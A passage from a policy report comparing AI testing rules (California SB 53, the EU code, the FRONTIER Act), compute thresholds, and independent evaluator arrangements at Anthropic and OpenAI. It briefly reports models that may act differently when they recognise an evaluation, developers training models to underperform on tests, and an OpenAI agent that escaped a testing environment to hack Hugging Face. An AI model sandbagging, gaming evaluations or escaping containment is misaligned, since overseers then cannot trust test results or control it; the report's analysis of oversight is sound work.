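If a rival publishes a plan with ten demanding tests and skips one to meet its launch date, it has broken California's law, even though it has learned far more about its model than the first company. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, or to write their plans vaguely enough that nobody can prove a breach. They can also weaken a plan later, since SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it.

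The state laws still have some value. They let the state enforce public promises that companies could once quietly drop, and they don't require a regulator that can design tests. Publication also lets rivals, researchers and courts see how weak a plan is. A victim suing for negligence could cite the ten tests in the rival's plan as evidence of what a careful developer does.

Congress may change or override these laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development specifically. It would also make large developers hire licensed verifiers within a year and every six months after that. The verifiers would judge both whether a developer had followed the rules and whether its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate, so the 200-question plan could fail.

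### How companies' documents compare with the code

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' publications against the EU code, using one model from each company. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which covers how companies make release decisions, lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

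The comparison shows what companies disclose, but does not establish whether they comply with the code. Some of the models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, came out before the code existed. A company might also run a good test and say little about it, or describe a poor one at length. Most of the evidence needed to judge compliance is in confidential reports to the AI Office. Outsiders can occasionally see a shortfall. For example, external testers had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of what the code treats as appropriate.

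Developers can write one document for both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary company, drawing mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. A company that published one would make its European commitments enforceable in California, because SB 53 requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

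### A fixed protocol or the "state of the art"

A legislature that wants to require good tests can write specific rules that set out the exact procedure, or it can set general principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes these as two ends of a spectrum. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than general principles and make it clearer to developers what the law requires, but they become outdated sooner and encourage box-ticking.

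If a law fixed the protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, every developer would have to run the same cyber tasks with the same tools and token budget. A regulator could then compare their models directly, and a developer that skipped the test would have no excuse. But a protocol from 2025 could already be useless. As with AISI's narrow cyber suite, its tasks could be too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and its token budget too small to reveal everything they can do.

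Developers can also prepare for a test they know in advance. They could train a model on similar questions to raise its score. If a high score would bring restrictions, they could instead train the model to do badly on the topics in the test.

The Volkswagen scandal shows how badly a test can mislead when the company being tested knows the procedure in advance. American regulators measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the car following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

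Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

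A model that behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation creates a problem similar to that of Volkswagen's cars, which detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them, except that no engineer has to program the model's deception. Repeating the official test more carefully wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen and may not expose such a model, so investigators need to vary the test conditions.

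But the fixed test also helped catch Volkswagen. The road results were alarming because there was a numerical limit to compare them with. The law also already banned software that switched off pollution controls outside the test. If the law had required only "state-of-the-art" emissions control, the company could have argued for years about what that meant.

Article 55 has this weakness because the developer makes the first judgement about what counts as state of the art. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. The code limits what the developer can argue by defining the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", meaning what developers generally accept as best. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test simply by showing that its rivals do the same, as it might in a negligence case. Proving a breach would still take experts who know what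 the best available test was at the time, and many of them work for the developers.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with general principles, watching closely how developers apply them, building up regulators' expertise quickly, and adding more specific rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, because an official who reads reports from several developers can see that one used a tenth as much computing power as the others, even if she couldn't have said in advance how much was right. But reading those reports takes time and staff, and without close oversight the approach would amount to trusting the developers.

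The most promising compromise is to fix the parts of a test that go out of date slowly and leave the tasks open to change. A law could always require developers to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, show how its scores change with more computing power, and keep full records of the runs. A public body could update the tasks every few months and keep some of them secret. Europe has taken a similar approach to cars since 2017, requiring new car models to pass a test on real roads, where traffic and weather vary, as well as one in the laboratory. For AI models, secret tasks would work only if someone other than the developer ran them. Outsiders usually need the developer to provide a model without its safeguards, whereas the West Virginia researchers could get hold of ordinary cars and drive them.

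## Which models must be tested, and when

A testing standard, however strict, has no effect on models the law doesn't cover. Legislators can choose which models to cover based on the computation used in training, the size of the company, what the model can do, or whether someone has changed it significantly. They also have to decide when tests are due, because developers may use a model internally for months before release, and the model can gain abilities after release.

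### Counting the computation used in training

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model will be. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

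SB 53's definition, published by the California Department of Technology, counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The AI Act's recitals also count the computation used to generate artificial training data.

Anthropic's figures show that the amount of computation used in training is now only a loose guide to a model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the count includes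 the later stages of training. One reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But the law requires no release report for its models below the threshold, however capable they are, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not require them to be tested. The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

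That margin may not last long. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the time *t* in years before 10^25 operations buy what 10^26 buy today is given by

10^26 / 6^*t* = 10^25, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3

After about 16 months, then, a developer could match today's 10^26 model and stay below the EU's line.

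The true figure could be higher or lower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate measured on the largest runs overstates the gain for a developer working at 10^25. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Extra computation may explain some of the faster fall, but the finding suggests that an efficiency estimate from 2025 could already be too low.

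Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over a fixed compute threshold. Over time, the law may therefore cover more ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones that developers trained efficiently.

Someone has to be able to raise or lower the threshold that determines which models are covered. The European Commission can do this for the AI Act, and can also add individual models that fall below the threshold. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definition of a covered developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

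The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but it includes no matching power to lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering advances in algorithms, and set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using only about 3 × 10^24. An official who concluded that such a model was dangerous would have to ask Congress to change the law.

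### Counting the company's money

Thresholds based on company size spare small companies the cost of compliance. Under SB 53, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a testing framework. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The FRONTIER Act measures size by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and places its heaviest duty, review by a licensed verifier, on the largest developers. A Michigan bill uses only spending, not computation, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

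| Rule | Training computation | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year, for the fuller duties |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
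| Michigan HB 4668 | None | At least $100 million spent in the past year and $5 million on a single model |

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued for protecting smaller developers when he objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that would cover models above 10^25 operations. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakened that comparison, since it showed that some models that advanced the frontier were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Sacks's concern about costs is still reasonable, and legislators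 could address it by combining a low compute threshold with a size test.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on a very capable model but not yet sold anything would have too little revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, so neither would require it to write a testing framework. Michigan's bill would cover it, because its test is based on what a company spends. A spending test can still miss capable models built cheaply by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 dealt with this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing.

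### Having to test before knowing whether to test

A law could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. This targets the danger itself, but only a test can show whether a model has the ability. A developer that has not tested its model can say it has no reason to think the law applies, and a regulator that can't order a test has no way to show otherwise.

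American chemical regulation had this problem for 40 years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding either that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and it reached people or the environment on a large scale. The agency also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary, and then issue a formal rule. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when its reviews began in 1979. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it first.

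Since Congress reformed the law in 2016, the EPA has been able to demand tests when it needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, without first finding evidence of risk or wide exposure. It can use an order, which is quicker than a rule, though it must explain why it needs the data. The agency must also decide on each new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical, so a company no longer benefits from missing data.

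A compute threshold resembles the old law's criterion for production and exposure, because the regulator can apply it without evidence of harm. But training compute is a weak guide to what a model can do, while the amount of a chemical in circulation is directly related to how many people it reaches. An AI law based on the 2016 reform would keep the threshold and also let the regulator order a test of a model below it, provided the regulator explained what information it needed.

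Another option is to give many models a cheap test, then run expensive tests on those that do well. The classified cyber benchmark in the voluntary American framework could serve as the first screen. So could pretraining loss, which developers already measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it with other measurements to set limits on development. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A screen also has to test the relevant capability, because a model that is mediocre at hacking may be excellent at virology.

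Capability thresholds are more useful once testing is compulsory. A law can then require human trials, stronger safeguards or a delayed release for models whose first results cross a threshold.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

Retesting a model after every small update would be wasteful, so laws tie retesting to significant changes. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, or the release of its weights. But a change qualifies only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so the developer again has to judge the danger before it knows whether it must assess it. The bill requires the under secretary to write clearer criteria within 180 days. Those criteria could name specific events, such as giving the model internet access or the ability to run code.

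Changes that other companies make to a model are harder to cover. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on virology papers, using a tiny fraction of the original computation. SB 53 does not count the firm as a frontier developer, because the firm itself has not used, and does not intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which fine-tuning rarely does. Both rules spare thousands of harmless projects from testing, but they leave nobody with a clear duty to test the virology model.

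### Before release is often too late

Testing a model during training gives the developer time to respond to any problems before the model is finished. The EU's code already requires lighter tests at chosen points in development. Early tests can't replace tests of the finished model, though, because a model that passes halfway through can still acquire a dangerous ability in the reinforcement learning that follows.

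The finished model may then stay inside the company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If the law requires a test only at release, employees could use such a model to write software or do AI research, and someone could steal its weights, long before it is tested.

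American proposals deal with internal use mostly through reports. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as deployed only when a third party receives it for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and normally send the government a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. SB 53 also provides for periodic summaries of any assessment of these risks. That schedule suits risks that change slowly, but a company could start using a much stronger model internally the day after sending its summary.

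California may go further. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A bill introduced the next month, SB 27, would impose a waiting period each time a developer changes a frontier model's weights. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that during this period the company could train the model, evaluate it, use it for safety and security, or sell access to it, but could not use it internally to automate frontier AI research. The rule would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. A waiting period would remove one reason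 to rush testing, though it would not guarantee that the tests are good.

Testing a model before internal use can't remove the danger completely, because the test itself involves running the model. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment. A developer therefore needs secure containment before the first serious capability test, and a law that sets a deadline for the test should also require that containment.

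Test results also go out of date after release. The EU's code requires developers to update a model's risk report when new facts undermine its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Having both requirements makes sense, since a rule based only on new facts depends on the developer noticing them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing access.

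### Models that anyone can download

None of those responses works once a developer has published the weights, so the last useful test comes before publication. Testers have to try the changes users could make, such as removing the model's refusals, fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools.

The bills address part of this. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to comply with the federal testing programme first. The FRONTIER Act would require a company that had sold access to a model to publish a new report when it released the weights. But the report may appear on the same day, which is too late for readers to prevent a mistake.

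Tests of closed models can give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap holds, an attack skill that testers find in a new closed model could be available to download about half a year later. Software maintainers could use that time to fix the flaws an open-weight model with that skill would exploit, but only if someone tests the closed model promptly and tells them what it can do.

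## Testing and auditing by independent organisations

Under most of the laws and bills described so far, developers run the tests themselves or choose who does. An independent tester, meaning an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government, could find problems that a developer misses or would rather not see. But independent testers carry out several kinds of check, and a company can pass some of them even if its model is very dangerous.

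The hypothetical developer with the 200-question biology test would pass an audit because it followed its own plan. Unlike an auditor or an outside tester, a reviewer of the plan's adequacy could reject it if 200 questions were not a sensible way to look for this danger. An outside tester would try to get pathogen instructions out of the model, and is the only one of the three who would produce new evidence about it.

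Audits still catch things that tests don't. An auditor could discover from a company's records that it had skipped a test it promised to run, while a tester with access only to the model probably could not. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

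The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) provides for both compliance audits and adequacy reviews. Under the text introduced in the House of Representatives, a "large" developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own published framework. The auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has access to records, staff and systems, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

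"Very large" developers must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", for both released models and those used internally. The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier has a right of access to the developer's systems and could test models, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to.

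The bill's new under secretary of commerce licenses verifiers. Applicants must submit a plan setting out their benchmarks and methods, their staff's qualifications and how they will keep up with the technology. They must also show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulations due within 180 days. Those regulations must require verifiers to report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leadership for independence. Existing very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client, so the duty never begins if nobody qualifies.

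The under secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of these:

- The verifier's plan was materially misleading, or the verifier departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the required level of safety.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

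A verifier can keep its licence when a model it checked proves unsafe, if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a good rule because it gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any limits on the verifier's access. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes this judgement, and publish a redacted version of the report. If new information overturns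 an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report it within seven days.

A bad report has few automatic consequences. A developer can face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to hire a verifier or misrepresenting its response, but the bill sets no fine for not making a recommended fix. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then restrict the model but doesn't have to.

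The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, because a small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence, so the under secretary would be almost the only check on its work.

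The House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it had gone no further by 9 September. Its three Republican and three Democratic sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If enacted, it would also override state requirements for outside audits of developers, including those in Illinois.

### A market in regulators

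The licensing scheme resembles an idea that Hadfield and Clark first circulated in 2019 and present in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Under their proposal, governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy a licensed regulator's services. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

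Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, so they hand the work to industry standards bodies. Unelected people then decide how much danger is worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make that decision, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways of enforcing it. A private regulator of banks, for instance, could build software that continually samples a bank's transactions, a kind of tool that Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build.

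The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose could write requirements and penalise violations, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verifiers can only make recommendations and refer problems to the authorities. The Act also gives private organisations part of the decision that Hadfield and Clark want to keep with government. Its definition of acceptable mitigation requires a verifier to decide the political question of how much economic benefit justifies a given chance of 50 deaths, unless the under secretary has already settled it in regulations.

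A regulatory market works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark suggest measuring outcomes such as how often a company approves fraudulent transactions. Fraud happens every day, so a lax regulator's clients would soon show poor figures. Catastrophes are so rare that a strict regulator and a lax one might both go ten years without any, and during that time developers would have good reason to choose the lax one. The government could instead count how often a regulator's clients report that a dangerous capability is absent when it is present, but it would have to test the models itself to find out.

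### Testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, independent testers work inside American developers by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report.

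Such redactions have already limited what one assessment could show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

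An earlier exercise had gone more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, since a study of how a company speeds up its own research mostly involves trade secrets. Evaluators with closer access may often learn more but be able to publish less of it.

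OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors with separate tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
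| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The agreements give the assessors considerable freedom to describe what they were not allowed to do. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain the limits of its work publicly was an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it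 independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted tighter limits. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

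Critics argue that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

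The four assessments also cover only part of what governments want to know. They focus on whether models misbehave during training and internal use, which is relevant to loss of control. None of the assessors is tasked with finding out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

### When the tested company chooses and pays

A tester who displeases a client may not get the next contract. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove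 its supervisor.

Refusing payment removes some of the pressure on a tester to please the developer, but a tester who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be agreeable. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but the two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and have yet to settle its terms.

The best evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, on 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, in which each factory picked and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers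 assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was more the incentives than the auditors' character. Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most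 of the cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The pollution board could also close a factory with extreme emissions, so an honest report had consequences that an AI assessment may not have. But the deception was so large that the worry about AI testers is hard to dismiss as cynicism.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Does anyone re-check the work? |
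|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A common pool | Yes, for a random sample |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | The developer | The bill provides for no re-check |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer, unless regulations change this | If the under secretary orders it |
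| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on it | No public arrangement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | No public arrangement |

None of the AI schemes uses random assignment or a common pool. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the Gujarat re-checks, because the under secretary can order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. Verifiers also know that an official who trusts them may never order one, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew that some of their readings would be repeated.

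Re-checking a capability test is also harder than re-measuring a factory chimney's emissions. A lenient auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, but a lenient AI tester can report the true score from a weak test, such as one that uses too few tokens or a poor prompt. Anyone who repeats that test will get the same reassuring result, so the team re-checking it has to choose its own way of drawing out the model's abilities.

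The other reforms would be fairly easy to adopt. The FRONTIER Act already has the under secretary collect fees from large developers to run a register of them, and a larger fee could also pay for the verifiers. Because so few organisations are qualified, random assignment might send biologists to study a cybersecurity problem, but the under secretary could choose the verifier instead. These reforms would matter more in AI than in most industries, because an accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, while a verifier with two clients that pay the same amount would lose half its income.

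### Supervised attacks on banks

Financial regulators also use private testers, but the company being tested hires them and a public authority oversees the work. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme for testing banks' defences against hackers. The regulators choose which institutions take part and agree with each one which of its important services to target. An accredited company studies who might attack the bank and how. Another accredited company then simulates attacks on the bank's real systems without telling most of the bank's staff, including its defenders. Afterwards the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulators follow up on it. The Bank of England has published summaries of common failings without naming the banks.

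Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the EU's most important financial institutions to undergo a similar exercise, called threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The responsible authority approves the scope beforehand, and the attack must last at least 12 weeks. Testers must have proven expertise, a good reputation and insurance. The largest banks must always use outside testers. Other institutions can sometimes use their own staff, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Afterwards the authority receives a summary of the findings and the repair plan, and issues a certificate that other EU countries' authorities recognise.

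The tested institution still pays for the test, so these schemes lack Gujarat's common pool. They rely on an official who follows the test as it happens and can object if the testers choose an easy target. The official can also question a weak method before anyone uses it, a problem that re-checking a score can miss.

This approach would suit tests of an AI developer's safeguards particularly well. An approved team could open ordinary accounts, try to extract weapons instructions from the public product over several weeks, and see whether the company's monitoring staff noticed, which a test announced in advance can't measure. The approach would be harder to apply to capability tests, which need a version without safeguards and so require the developer's help. Banks also have a strong interest in an honest test, since hackers steal from them and their customers. A developer's losses are much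 less direct when someone uses its model to attack a stranger.

### Whether five developers need a testing industry

OpenAI's proposals for federal law would have the government certify outside assessors. In a commentary on the proposals, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology questions the need for a private testing industry. Governments usually turn to such assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with the cloud-computing services sold to American federal agencies, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. Khan argues that government assessment could start sooner and be more independent, since no assessor would depend on a fee from the company it examines. It would also keep the work close to the classified knowledge that some weapons tests require. The private industry hardly exists yet, so the government would have to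 help build it before relying on it.

The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports Khan's point about volume. Five developers that each need a report every six months would need ten regular reports a year. The bill provides for a licensing system, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual congressional study of the market, which seems excessive for ten reports. The workload would be heavier than this, because verifiers must also respond to new capabilities and safety incidents, and each developer has many models in use. She accepts that growing numbers of models and internal uses could justify a mix of public and private assessment.

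Hadfield and Clark's doubts about public-sector innovation look weaker than they did in 2019, because AISI has since built some of the most demanding cyber tests in use. But a government assessor has to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Khan warns that it would probably need to hire people from those companies, which would bring back the problem of social ties, and that these officials might want to return to their old employers. Private evaluators can also publish conclusions that a government would prefer to keep quiet. METR told the public that Anthropic had withheld most of its best evidence, which a public agency bound by secrecy rules might not have been able to do.

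With so few developers, the case for direct government testing is strongest for biological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, where classified knowledge matters and a tester does not need to publish the details. Reviewing a company's conduct takes people who can spend months reading its records and talking to its staff, and outside organisations already do some of this. These organisations would be harder to pressure if a public official chose them and paid them from a levy on developers, and if the law guaranteed their access.

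## Government testing by agreement with developers

A public institute that wants to test a new frontier model usually needs the developer's permission. The model runs on the developer's computers, and neither British nor American law gives the two leading institutes, AISI and CAISI, a general right to examine it. They depend on agreements in which the developer gives them access and gets free testing by experts who may know things its own staff don't.

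### The British and American institutes

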